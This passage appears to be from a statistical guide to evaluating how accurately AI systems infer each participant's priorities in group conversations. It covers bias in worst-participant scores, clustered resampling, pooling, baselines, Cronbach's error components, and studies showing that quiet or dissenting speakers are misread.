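|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Using four times as many items only roughly halves the bias. This is another reason not to compare raw minimums from groups of different sizes, since a system that infers everyone's priorities equally well will seem to do worse on its lowest-scoring participant in larger groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) describes the same effect for image classifiers, where expected worst-group accuracy drops as the number of groups grows, and suggests averaging the three worst groups instead. In the five-person example, averaging the two lowest scores gives about 0.70, which cuts the bias by a third.

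The measured gap between the best-served and worst-served people has the opposite bias. In the same five-person group, the highest score exceeds the lowest by 0.28 on average, although the true gap is zero. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) simulated six common measures of disparity between groups and found that all of them exaggerate it.

Items from a single ranking increase sampling error further because they are not independent. If a system puts Topic last when it belongs first, it gets every pair that includes Topic wrong. Five issues form ten pairs, but for random guesses the share of correct pairs varies as much as it would with six independent items.

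The identity of the lowest scorer is also unreliable, and ten items are rarely enough to identify the worst-served member of a meeting. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) compares four groups over many evaluations. When each group had its own decision threshold, the group that most often ranked worst did so in only 30 to 41% of evaluations, compared with 25% if all four were equally likely to rank worst.

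### Corrections for the minimum

A simulation shows how low the average minimum score would be if the system inferred everyone's priorities equally well. The evaluator assigns every participant the system's overall accuracy, keeps the real group sizes and item counts, draws random scores, and averages the lowest score from each conversation. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a range to compare with the observed average. If the items come from rankings, the simulation should generate whole rankings with a realistic number of errors instead of drawing each pair separately.

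Suppose the observed minimum averages 0.66 in two-person calls and 0.62 in five-person meetings, with ten independent items per participant and an overall accuracy of 0.80. The calls show more sign of uneven service, even though their minimum is higher, because it is 0.07 below their reference of 0.73, while the meetings' minimum is only 0.03 below their reference of 0.65.

Another correction is to choose the worst-served person using half of the items and score that person on the other half. In the five-person group with equal true accuracies, the chosen person averages 0.59 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. When one person really is misread, this method overestimates the lowest accuracy. If one member's true accuracy is 0.40 and the other four are at 0.80, choosing on five items identifies the right person only 76% of the time, and the second-half score averages 0.49. The raw minimum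 over all ten items averages 0.39 in that case, because the other members seldom score below someone so much less accurately read. Reporting both figures shows whether the raw minimum is mostly due to luck. The two halves must not share errors, so they should come from separate conversations with the same people rather than from pairs in one ranking.

Low percentiles of participants' scores across many conversations don't depend on group size, but chance still lowers them. If each participant is scored on ten items and everyone's true accuracy is 0.80, the 10th percentile of scores is 0.60. A reported 10th percentile therefore also needs to be compared with one from a simulation in which all participants have the same true accuracy.

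Lum and colleagues prefer to estimate how much true accuracy varies between groups, by subtracting the part of the variance that luck explains. Applied to participants, this gives

True variance = variance of the scores − average sampling variance

For a participant with score s on N independent items, s(1 − s)/(N − 1) estimates the sampling variance of the score. If the variance of scores across participants is 0.029 and the average sampling variance is 0.0145, half of the variance comes from sampling error. The other half reflects differences in the system's true accuracy between participants, with a standard deviation of 0.12, but it doesn't identify the participants for whom accuracy is low.

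### Participants in one conversation are not independent

Five people in the same meeting share a topic, a transcript and its errors, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. For example, if the transcription software swaps the speaker labels for Ana and Ben, the AI may misread both of them. Five people from one meeting therefore provide less information about the AI's accuracy than five people from five meetings.

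Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language-model evaluation. If r is the correlation between the scores of two participants in the same conversation and n is the group size, then

Design effect = 1 + (n − 1)r

Effective number of participants = number of participants / design effect

With five people per conversation and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. A dataset of 500 participants in 100 conversations therefore carries as much information about average accuracy as 500/1.8, or about 278, independent participants. If group sizes vary, the design effect is larger than the average size implies, and it should be calculated with Σn²/Σn in place of n. With equal numbers of two-person and eight-person conversations, the average size is still five, but the design effect is 2.16, and 500 participants carry as much information as about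 231 independent ones.

The evaluator can estimate r from the scores. Let W be the average variance within conversations and B be n times the variance of the conversation averages. For groups of equal size,

r = (B − W) / (B + (n − 1)W)

For example, if B = 0.072, W = 0.032 and n = 5, then r = 0.2. The variance of the conversation averages is 0.0144, so the standard error of the macro average over 100 conversations is √(0.0144/100) = 0.012. Treating the 500 participants as independent would give 0.009.

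The difference can be much larger. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) computed standard errors for Anthropic models on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Speech researchers handle the same problem with mixed-effects models, which give each speaker a personal error level as well as the average for their group. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) introduced this approach for speech-recognition errors. Liu (2026) applied it in *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*. On 2,620 recorded utterances from 40 speakers, an audio model's word error rate for men was 0.72 times its rate for women. A regression that treated the utterances as independent gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.79 for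 this ratio. When Liu added a personal term for each speaker, the estimate became 0.78 and the interval widened to 0.60 to 1.01, which includes equal error rates. The interval widened because the number of speakers limits the evidence about gender, even when each speaker reads many sentences.

For group conversations, the model needs a term for each participant and another for each conversation:

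log-odds that an item is right = average for the type of participant + participant term + conversation term

A participant's type might be "quiet" or "talkative". The model estimates how much scores vary between participants and between conversations, and widens the interval for the difference between types to account for that variation.

### Resampling whole conversations

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the original one. It has to draw whole conversations to preserve the dependence between participants. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software that resamples whole clusters, which here are conversations.

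1. Compute the chosen score on all C conversations, for example the mean of the conversation minimums.
2. Draw C conversations at random with replacement. Keep every participant and every item in each, and count a conversation twice if it comes up twice.
3. Compute the score again on the drawn conversations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

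If the same team meets every week, its meetings are not independent either, and the evaluator should draw whole teams.

Resampling the items within each participant as well would add sampling noise a second time. In the five-person example, it would lower the expected minimum from 0.65 to roughly 0.6. Lum and colleagues demonstrated the problem by resampling individuals within 100 groups that all had the same true accuracy. In 1,000 simulations, the 95% intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero, even after a correction for sampling error in the original scores. A further correction for the noise added by resampling raised coverage to 99.7%. Resampling only whole conversations avoids this added noise but leaves the original bias, so the interval for a mean minimum should be compared with the simulated reference, not the overall accuracy.

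The bootstrap also needs enough conversations. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every case. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items. For methods that adjust standard errors for clusters, *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters and gives a false-positive rate of 8 to 12% for a nominal 5% test with 11 to 20 clusters. In a group evaluation, these thresholds apply to the number of conversations, not the number of participants or items.

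Scores that are averages over conversations allow simpler intervals. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an ordinary average over many questions, and the mean of the conversation minimums is an ordinary average if each conversation counts as one observation. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the minimums divided by √C. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals based on such standard errors are too narrow in small evaluations. In their simulations with 100 yes-or-no items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

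The problem is most obvious when a system makes no mistakes. If it misreads nobody in 20 conversations, the usual formula gives a 100% success rate with no uncertainty. For the same result, the Wilson interval, which both Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo recommend for yes-or-no data, runs from 84% to 100%. For clustered items in small samples, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave accurate intervals at every sample size they tried.

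### Comparing two systems

Two systems should read the same conversations, so that an unusually hard meeting affects both. The evaluator subtracts one system's score from the other's within each conversation and analyses the C differences:

Standard error of the average difference = standard deviation of the differences / √C

If both systems' scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between them. The bootstrap reflects this reduction if each draw uses the same conversations for both systems.

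With few conversations, a sign-flip test is a good way to check whether two systems differ. If the systems were equally good, each conversation's score difference would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the evaluator flips the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. The test also shows when a dataset is too small to be conclusive. With five conversations there are 32 combinations, so even if System B wins all five, the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 2/32, or about 0.06.

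When many systems are compared by their minimum scores, the best one may owe its lead to luck. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) compared instructions for language models by accuracy on the worst-served group. On one test, the best of 36 instructions raised the worst group's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, but luck alone would have given the best of 36 a gain of 2.7 points on average. An evaluator who tries many systems and reports the best needs a similar estimate of the gain expected from luck.

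On another test, one instruction improved accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points. The lowest score for any language rose by only 2.4 points, because German became the worst. Marchenko and Somov therefore also track the group that was worst at the start. Their groups had hundreds of test examples each, but the method is risky with ten items per person. In the five-person group with equal true accuracies, the person who scores lowest under one system averages 0.65 there and 0.80 under another equally good system with independent errors, an apparent gain of 15 points. The evaluator should use separate items to choose whom to track.

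### Repeated predictions are not new participants

A system may update its prediction for each person after every turn, and an evaluator may run the whole system several times. Both add rows of data without adding people. If a system makes five predictions about each of 500 participants, the 2,500 rows still describe 500 participants in 100 conversations. Likewise, Baygin and colleagues count 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people as only 30 independent units for any claim about new people.

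The evaluator should first average each participant's scores over runs. If the AI makes predictions at successive turns, the evaluator should either combine their scores into one per participant, for example with weights that favour early turns, or analyse each stage of the conversation separately.

Extra runs still reduce the part of the error that comes from the system's own randomness. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from which questions happened to be in the test, or in this case which people and conversations. Setting the model to always give its most likely answer does not replace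 extra runs, because it can change the average score and make results vary more between questions.

### Pulling thin scores toward a reference

A score of two out of five tells an evaluator little about one person, but scores for similar people can help. Partial pooling combines the two:

Pooled estimate = (items right + k × reference) / (number of items + k)

The prior weight k is the number of items that the reference score counts as. With two of five items right, a reference score of 0.80 and k = 10, the estimate is (2 + 8)/15 = 0.667. With 20 of 50 right, the estimate is 28/60 = 0.467, much closer to the person's own score of 0.40.

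The reference p should get more weight when people's true accuracy varies less. If A is the variance of true accuracy around p, a suitable weight is p(1 − p)/A − 1. The standard deviation of 0.12 estimated earlier gives A = 0.0145 and, with p = 0.80, a weight of 10.

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on language models' accuracy by topic. The reference for each topic was a regression prediction based on features such as the topic's description and the model's confidence. The mean squared error of the pooled estimates was about 30% lower than that of the raw topic scores and about 20% lower than that of the regression alone. Confidence intervals were about 20% narrower, and most still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, a little short of the intended 95%. On one collection of text-generation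 tasks, however, the raw scores were more accurate than the pooled estimates.

Pulling quiet participants' scores toward the overall average can hide a system's lower accuracy for them. Suppose its true accuracy is 0.50 for quiet people and 0.80 overall, and each quiet person has five items. Pulling their scores toward 0.80 with a weight of 10 gives an average of (2.5 + 8)/15 = 0.70, which shrinks the deficit from 0.30 to 0.10. Quiet people are affected most because they tend to have the fewest items. In clinical trials, the bias is likewise expected to be larger for subgroups that differ from the whole population (*Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups*, 2024).

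The reference for a quiet participant should therefore be the average for people with similar airtime. In this example it is 0.50, so the average for quiet people does not change, and someone with two of five right gets (2 + 5)/15 = 0.467. But if the reference is based mostly on quiet people who agree with the group, like Dana, it would make System A look better for Eli than it is. If there are enough dissenting participants, they need their own reference.

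Pooled estimates also need intervals that contain the true value at the stated rate. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) compared two ways of estimating school achievement in small subgroups. A standard hierarchical model produced narrow intervals that missed the true value far too often, while a model that adjusted the amount of borrowing for each predictor came close to the intended coverage.

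Pooling suits estimates of each participant's accuracy, but the lowest pooled estimate can't replace a corrected minimum, because pooled estimates vary less than the true accuracies. With ten items per participant and a weight of 10, the variance of the estimates is only about half the true variance, so the lowest estimate will usually be too high.

### How many conversations to collect

Miller's sample-size formula, with conversations in place of questions, gives the number needed to detect a difference δ:

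C = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ² ≈ 7.85 × V/δ²

Here V is the variance of the difference within a conversation. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The result is sensitive to V. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions with V = 1/9, but the example's stated assumptions imply V = 1/12, which reduces the number to 727.

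Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a system reads the quietest of five people worse than the other four. If participants' scores have variance σ² and correlation r, the difference between the quietest person's score and the average of the others has variance

V = σ² × (1 − r) × (1 + 1/4)

The correlation reduces V here because conditions that affect the whole conversation cancel out. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and r = 0.2, V is 0.04. If each participant has only one yes-or-no item and the system gets 80% of them right, the standard deviation is 0.4 and V is 0.16. For a comparison of two systems' macro averages, V is 0.0144 if the standard deviation is 0.2 and the correlation between the systems' conversation averages is 0.5.

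| True difference | Two systems, macro average | Quietest against the rest, standard deviation 0.2 | Quietest against the rest, one item each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 12 | 32 | 126 |
| 0.05 | 46 | 126 | 503 |
| 0.03 | 126 | 349 | 1,396 |

The figures below about 50 are too low, because the normal approximation behind the formula is unreliable with so few conversations. The middle column also assumes that quiet people's scores vary no more than anyone else's. Their scores will vary more if they have fewer items, so it is better to estimate V from a pilot of a few dozen conversations than to assume a value.

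Rare failures need a separate sample-size calculation. If a system reverses a participant's priorities in 2% of conversations, an evaluator needs 149 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

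## Finding out why quiet or dissenting participants are misread

After ruling out luck, an evaluator still needs to explain why particular people get low scores. System A reversed the order of Eli's priorities, and the cause could be that he spoke little or that he disagreed with the group. If he said too little for the AI to infer his priorities, it should ask him what he wants or decline to guess. Asking may not help if the AI ignored what he had already said.

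### Four kinds of participant

A participant can be talkative or quiet, and can agree with the group or dissent, which makes four combinations. The table gives invented pairwise accuracies for three systems with different tendencies.

| The system's habit | Talkative, agrees | Quiet, agrees | Talkative, dissents | Quiet, dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the group's usual order | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
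| Reads individuals, but guesses at random when evidence is thin | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Reads individuals, but gives the usual order when evidence is thin | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Suppose a test includes three systems: one always gives the group's usual order of priorities, one gives that order only when a person has said too little to judge, and one guesses at random when a person has said too little. If every talkative person in the test agrees with the group and every quiet person dissents, all three systems do well on the talkative people and badly on the quiet ones. Including quiet people who agree with the group identifies the system that guesses at random, because it does badly on them while the other two do well. Telling those two apart requires talkative dissenters, because only the system that always gives the usual order does badly on them.

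The committee has no talkative dissenter. System A does as well for Dana, who has 10% of the talk, as for Ben, who has 30%, so low airtime alone does not explain its errors. It also missed the one pair on which Ben differs from the others, although he spoke a lot, but a single pair is weak evidence. System A gives everyone the order CDPT, which is both the group's usual order and that of Ana, who talks most. The system may just be copying whoever talks most, and only a talkative dissenter could settle whether it is.

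Some combinations of traits are rare. If a fifth of participants are quiet and a fifth dissent, independently of each other, only 4% are both, or 20 people in a hundred five-person meetings. In real meetings, quietness and dissent may also be correlated, because people who find themselves outnumbered may stop talking. A role-play avoids this correlation if the experimenter randomly assigns the dissenting order of priorities and, separately, the instruction to say little. Simulated speakers do not always follow such instructions, as Choi and Nixon found, so the evaluator should sort participants by how much they actually spoke.

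### Scoring by airtime and by distance from the usual order

To find the usual order, the evaluator checks which issue most participants rank higher in each pair. No two committee members share an order, but on every pair at least three of the five agree, which gives CDPT. Majorities sometimes contradict each other, as when most participants prefer Cost to Date, Date to Place, and Place to Cost. In that case, the usual order is the one with the fewest pairwise disagreements, added up across all participants.

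A participant's distance from it is

dᵢ = pairs on which participant i departs from the usual order / all pairs

The distance is 0 for Ana, 1/6 for Ben, Chen and Dana, and 1 for Eli. Airtime also needs a common scale, because a 20% share is small in a pair and large in a group of ten. Multiplying each person's share aᵢ by the group size n gives naᵢ, which is 1 for someone who speaks an equal share, 2 for Ana and 0.25 for Eli. Reasonable bands are up to 0.5, between 0.5 and 1.5, and 1.5 or more.

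The simplest analysis is a grid of airtime bands against distance bands, showing the average score and number of people in each cell. A plot of score against distance is also useful. A system that gives everyone the usual order scores exactly 1 − dᵢ in pairwise accuracy, so its points fall on a line with a slope of −1, as System A's do. System B does about as well for Eli as for most of the others, so its best-fitting line has a slope of −0.08.

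A grid cannot handle many causes at once, so with enough data the evaluator should fit them together. The model for separating quiet from talkative people, with its terms for each participant and conversation, extends easily:

log-odds that an item is right = b₀ + b₁naᵢ + b₂dᵢ + b₃naᵢdᵢ + b₄ log(1 + mᵢ) + b₅qᵢ + b₆qᵢ² + participant term + conversation term

Here mᵢ is the number of preference statements the participant made, and qᵢ is the average position of their remarks in the transcript, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The squared term allows for systems that neglect the middle of a long text. The product naᵢdᵢ is included to test for the habit in the table's last row. If b₃ is positive, extra airtime helps dissenters more than it helps people who agree. Airtime and distance are both measured relative to their averages, so b₁ and b₂ describe a typical participant.

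Fitting the model both with and without the preference statements helps show why quiet people get worse predictions. If the airtime effect is large without the statements and close to zero with them, the reason is that quiet people reveal less. If the effect persists, something else about low airtime is making the predictions worse, such as software that drops short turns.

### The majority-order baseline

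The majority-order baseline assigns the usual order to every participant, as System A does for the committee. Its pairwise accuracy there is 0.70 when each person has equal weight and 0.858 when people are weighted by airtime. Because the evaluator works out the usual order from the true answers, no method that gives everyone the same order can get more pairs right. A system that beats the baseline must therefore have given different orders to some participants.

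The score for doing so has the same form as the correction for chance, with the baseline's average b̄ in place of the random average:

Improvement over baseline = (s̄ − b̄) / (1 − b̄)

It is 1 for a perfect system, 0 for one that only matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse. It has to be calculated from averages over many people, because for someone like Ana, whose priorities are in the usual order, the baseline already scores 1 and the formula would divide by zero.

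In small groups, leaving each person's own answer out of the usual order they are compared with makes the baseline too weak. For the committee, the baseline falls to 0.55, with half credit for tied pairs, and System A is credited with an improvement of 0.33 even though it did not tell any of the participants apart.

Both systems have an average improvement of 0 in pairwise accuracy. This average hides that System B gains four correct pairs for Eli and loses one for each of the other participants. Splitting the pairs into those where a participant follows the usual order and those where they depart from it reveals the difference.

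| Score | System A (the baseline) | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, pairwise accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Improvement, top-1 accuracy | 0 | 0.50 |
| Departures from the usual order that it found | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Pairs in the usual order that it got right | 21 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Share of departures found minus share of false departures | 0 | 0.44 |

A false departure is a pair on which the participant follows the usual order but the system reverses it. System B reports seven false departures among 21 pairs, so the last row is 7/9 − 7/21. Random guessing and the baseline both average 0 on this measure. Assigning everyone the same order, other than the usual one, can score slightly above 0 because departures cluster on the pairs that divide the group. For example, assigning everyone DCPT scores 0.08. The measure gives departures the same total weight as the far more common agreements,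 so it suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a system notices disagreement at all.

Research on "digital twins", language models that answer questions in place of a particular person, shows how much a baseline can change the interpretation of a model's accuracy. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people's answers with those of their twins across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, where error is a fraction of the answer scale.

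| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The full twin closes 32% of the gap between random answers and a perfect score, and 5% of the gap between a model that knows nothing about the person and a perfect score. An evaluator of group conversations can build a similar baseline by giving the AI the list of issues without the transcript and asking for a typical participant's priorities. This shows how much of the score comes from general knowledge, such as the fact that most committees worry about cost.

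### One correlation over everyone's ratings

A common shortcut is to stack all the participants' true ratings in one column and the predicted ratings in another, then compute a single correlation. The committee would have 20 rows, one for each member's ranking of each issue. Since every member uses each rank from 1 to 4 once, the stacked correlation equals the average of their Spearman correlations, which is 0.48 for both systems.

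System A scores 0.48 because it ranks Cost high and Topic low, as participants tend to do. This works better the more participants agree. Without Eli, its stacked correlation would be 0.85, even though it would still predict the same priorities for everyone.

To remove what the group has in common, the evaluator subtracts each issue's average true rank from the true ranks and its average predicted rank from the predicted ranks, then correlates the differences. This correlation across people measures how well the AI identifies who cares more than others about an issue. It is 0.52 for System B. It is undefined for System A, whose predictions are the same for every person, so the subtraction leaves only zeros. Software may return an error or an empty cell, which the evaluator should report as no ability to tell people apart.

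The choice of correlation has confused comparisons between published results. Peng and colleagues note that an earlier study of digital twins reported a much higher correlation than theirs, but computed it across questions within each person. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations both within each person and across people for several recent models, and those within a person were consistently higher. On a set of 17 decision tasks, most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were within the range expected from random answers.

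### Accuracy about the group and accuracy about the person

Psychologists met this problem in the early 1950s, when they measured "empathy" by asking one person to predict another's questionnaire answers and adding up the errors. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a report that became a well-known article in 1955, showed with algebra that such a score mixes four abilities. In a group conversation where participants rate the importance of each issue from 1 to 10, the four abilities would be as follows.

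| Cronbach's component | What the AI has to know |
|---|---|
| Elevation | How high the group's ratings are overall |
| Differential elevation | Which people give high ratings to everything |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which issues the group as a whole rates highest |
| Differential accuracy | Which people rate a particular issue unusually high or low |

With rankings, or weights that add up to 100, everyone has the same average rating and elevation drops out. Let tᵢₖ be the rank that participant i gives issue k, pᵢₖ the predicted rank, and t̄ₖ and p̄ₖ their averages over participants. The squared error per participant then splits into two parts:

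(1/n) × ΣᵢΣₖ(pᵢₖ − tᵢₖ)² = Σₖ(p̄ₖ − t̄ₖ)² + (1/n) × ΣᵢΣₖ[(pᵢₖ − p̄ₖ) − (tᵢₖ − t̄ₖ)]²

The left part of the sum is error about the group and the right part is error about how individuals differ from it.

| Squared error | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| About the group | 1.36 | 1.52 |
| About differences between people | 3.84 | 3.68 |
| Total | 5.20 | 5.20 |

Although System B can tell people apart and System A cannot, their errors about differences between people are nearly the same. Cronbach's analysis explains why. Let V be the true variation between people, which is 3.84 here, and r the correlation between predicted and true values across people. A system that treats everyone alike has an error of V. A system whose predictions vary as much as people do has an error of 2(1 − r)V, which is smaller than V only if r is above 0.5. System B's r is 0.52, just above that threshold.

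A judge with some insight can therefore do worse than one with none, by predicting differences between people that are too large. Cronbach advises a judge with poor evidence to "treat people as if they were very nearly alike". The error is smallest, at (1 − r²)V, when the predicted differences are r times as large as the true ones. Complete rankings don't allow a judge to shrink the differences this way, but if System B predicted numerical weights with the same correlation, it could cut its error from 3.68 to 2.80 by roughly halving the differences it predicts.

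So a total error score rewards a system for falling back on the usual order of priorities whenever it is unsure, which is sensible on average but bad for dissenters. Cronbach recommended measuring the components of the error separately. In his illustration, eight job candidates interviewed one another and predicted each other's answers. Their predictions of how the group's average answer varied from item to item had an average correlation above 0.7 with the truth, but the correlations were generally low for their predictions of how people differed. The tendency to predict large differences was consistent from item to item (a reliability of 0.79), but skill at predicting differences was not (0.18). He warned against generalizing from eight people.

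Later research on first impressions uses the terms normative and distinctive accuracy for roughly the same distinction. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* points out that someone can seem to understand a stranger just by knowing what people are typically like. In *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions*, people's judgments of strangers tracked the typical personality profile with a coefficient of 0.64, compared with 0.12 for the stranger's own distinctive profile. For traits that are hard to observe, the figures were 0.85 and 0.08. Humans also rely on what is typical when they have little evidence, which complicates using them as a standard for AI.

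### Missing evidence or unused evidence

Careful human readers are still the most direct check on whether a transcript contains enough evidence. They read the same transcript as the AI and answer the same questions. If h is their score, the AI's shortfall splits into a part that they share and a part that they do not:

1 − s = (1 − h) + (h − s)

Suppose the AI scores 0.80 for talkative people and 0.55 for quiet ones. If human readers score 0.90 and 0.65, their score also drops by 25 points, probably because the quiet people gave little evidence of their priorities. If human readers score 0.90 and 0.85, they beat the AI by 10 points on talkative people and 30 points on quiet ones, so the quiet people revealed a good deal that the AI did not use. Human readers may also assume that a quiet person agrees with everyone else, so the comparison should include a separate score for departures from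 the usual order of priorities.

Editing the transcript takes fewer resources and tests the AI on its own. Each change below applies to one participant at a time, and the evaluator scores only the predictions about that person.

| Change to the transcript | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the participant's remarks | The prediction stays the same | The AI was not using them |
| Keep only the participant's remarks | The score rises | Other people's remarks were misleading the AI |
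| Keep only the participant's remarks | The score falls | The AI needed the context, or had been relying on the usual order |
| Cut a talkative person's remarks to a quiet person's length | The score falls to the level for quiet people | Quiet people are misread for lack of evidence |
| Add one clear statement of the participant's first priority | The prediction does not change | The AI overlooks even strong evidence |

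Remarks are often hard to understand out of context. If Eli answers "not that one again" to a proposal from Ana, the evaluator should keep enough of her proposal to make his reply understandable, but remove her reasons for it.

Cutting a participant's remarks needs the most care. If Ana speaks 2,400 words of a 6,000-word meeting and Eli speaks 300, the evaluator would cut Ana's remarks to 300 words, repeat this with several different selections, and average the scores. But System A would get Ana's order of priorities right even if she had said nothing, because hers is the usual order. The test is therefore informative only for talkative participants who dissent, or for the pairs of priorities that a participant ranks differently from the group.

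The evaluator should also try cutting each participant's contributions to the same number of preference statements, because relevance can matter more than length. When Zhang and Ma asked language models to predict people's answers to a personality test, using only the earlier answers most related to personality worked nearly as well as using all of them, and sometimes better, while using only demographic facts worked less well.

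In live groups, an experimenter can encourage quiet members to say more, which gives an AI more evidence of their priorities. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 281 groups of five to discuss a decision with no facilitator, a written reminder to share information, a human facilitator or GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The AI facilitator raised the contribution of the least engaged members, though the groups' decisions did not improve significantly. The study did not test whether an AI could then infer members' priorities better, but the same design could be used to do so. If predictions about the least talkative members improved in the facilitated groups, a lack of evidence was part of the reason they were misread.

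### Evidence from summaries and negotiations

No published study appears to have measured how an AI's accuracy about a person's priorities changes with how much that person speaks. The closest evidence is on summaries of many people's views and on negotiations between two agents.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) isolates dissent fairly well, because each person contributes one written opinion and nobody can dominate the discussion. The study's dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and 4,500 human assessments of AI summaries. The assessments are used to train a small judge model that scores, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion. The researchers also collected 1,000 more opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and compared minority views with the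 rest.

| How the study defined a minority opinion | Gap, tariffs | Gap, AI in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| The writer thought that most Americans would disagree | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Software found the text unusual among similar opinions | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Random groups of opinions differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance and group size do not explain the gaps. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 on the benchmark's overall score.

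The two definitions picked out mostly different people. Only 9 to 10% of those who met either definition of a minority met both. Many people who felt outnumbered had written ordinary, hesitant texts, saying for example that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. Writers with unusual reasoning, such as one who linked tariffs to conversations about race, often did not think of themselves as a minority. On tariffs, the software looked for unusual texts separately among supporters, opponents and neutral writers, so it detected rare arguments rather than rare positions. Neither definition matches a dissenting participant in a group conversation, which is a good reason to calculate dissent from private rankings.

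Two limits weaken the result as evidence about misreading. A summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave things out, so a model may understand a rare view and still omit it. The judge model's scores also correlated with human assessments at only about 0.48. If the judge is less reliable on unusual or hesitant texts, it could produce part of the gap, and the comparison with random groups would not reveal this.

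In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) examined several causes together. They had five language models summarize 50 European Parliament debates, containing 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. A separate model then reconstructed each speaker's contribution from the summary alone. They used a text-similarity measure to compare each reconstruction with the original speech, giving each speech a fidelity score that falls if the summary omits the speaker or gives their view to someone else. Human annotators judged 96% of a sample of reconstructions accurate.

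Speaking order had the strongest effect. The table shows the fidelity that the study's regression coefficients imply for the first, middle and last speakers.

| Model | Method | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Whole debate at once | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | In stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | Whole debate at once | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | In stages | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
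| Phi-4 | Whole debate at once | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4 | In stages | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

In the staged method, the model first summarizes each speech under fixed headings (issue, position, argument and proposal), then merges the entries under each heading across speeches, and finally writes the summary. This largely evened out the effect of speaking order, partly by representing the first speakers less faithfully. A version without the merging step widened the differences for the two smallest models. With Phi-4, fidelity stayed at 0.08 for speakers in the middle but rose to 0.55 for the last speaker. Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the effect of speaking order, and with GPT-5 it lowered fidelity throughout the debate.

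The larger models also summarized speeches less faithfully when the original language had less online text, even when they worked from official English translations. Some of this gap may come from the translations or from the similarity measure, which is less reliable in those languages. Several models represented speakers from left-of-centre parties better, mainly because the summaries included more of what those speakers had said, not because they distorted others' views.

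With Phi-4, the party difference appeared only after the staged method reduced the effect of speaking order. Before that, the summaries left out so many speakers that any pattern by party was hidden. This is a reason to estimate the causes jointly and to repeat the analysis after fixing the largest one. The regressions do not include speech length, so they do not show whether brief speakers fared worse. The debates are from 2005 and 2006, and newer models may handle long transcripts better.

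A participant may also differ from the AI itself, or from the user it represents. *Mind or Message?* tested the effect of this difference with 160 negotiations between pairs of AI agents over five issues. The researchers gave each transcript to a model that had its own table of points for the issues, then changed only that table. When the model's points matched those of the negotiator it was judging, it correctly named that negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time. When its points were inverted, accuracy fell to 51.6%.

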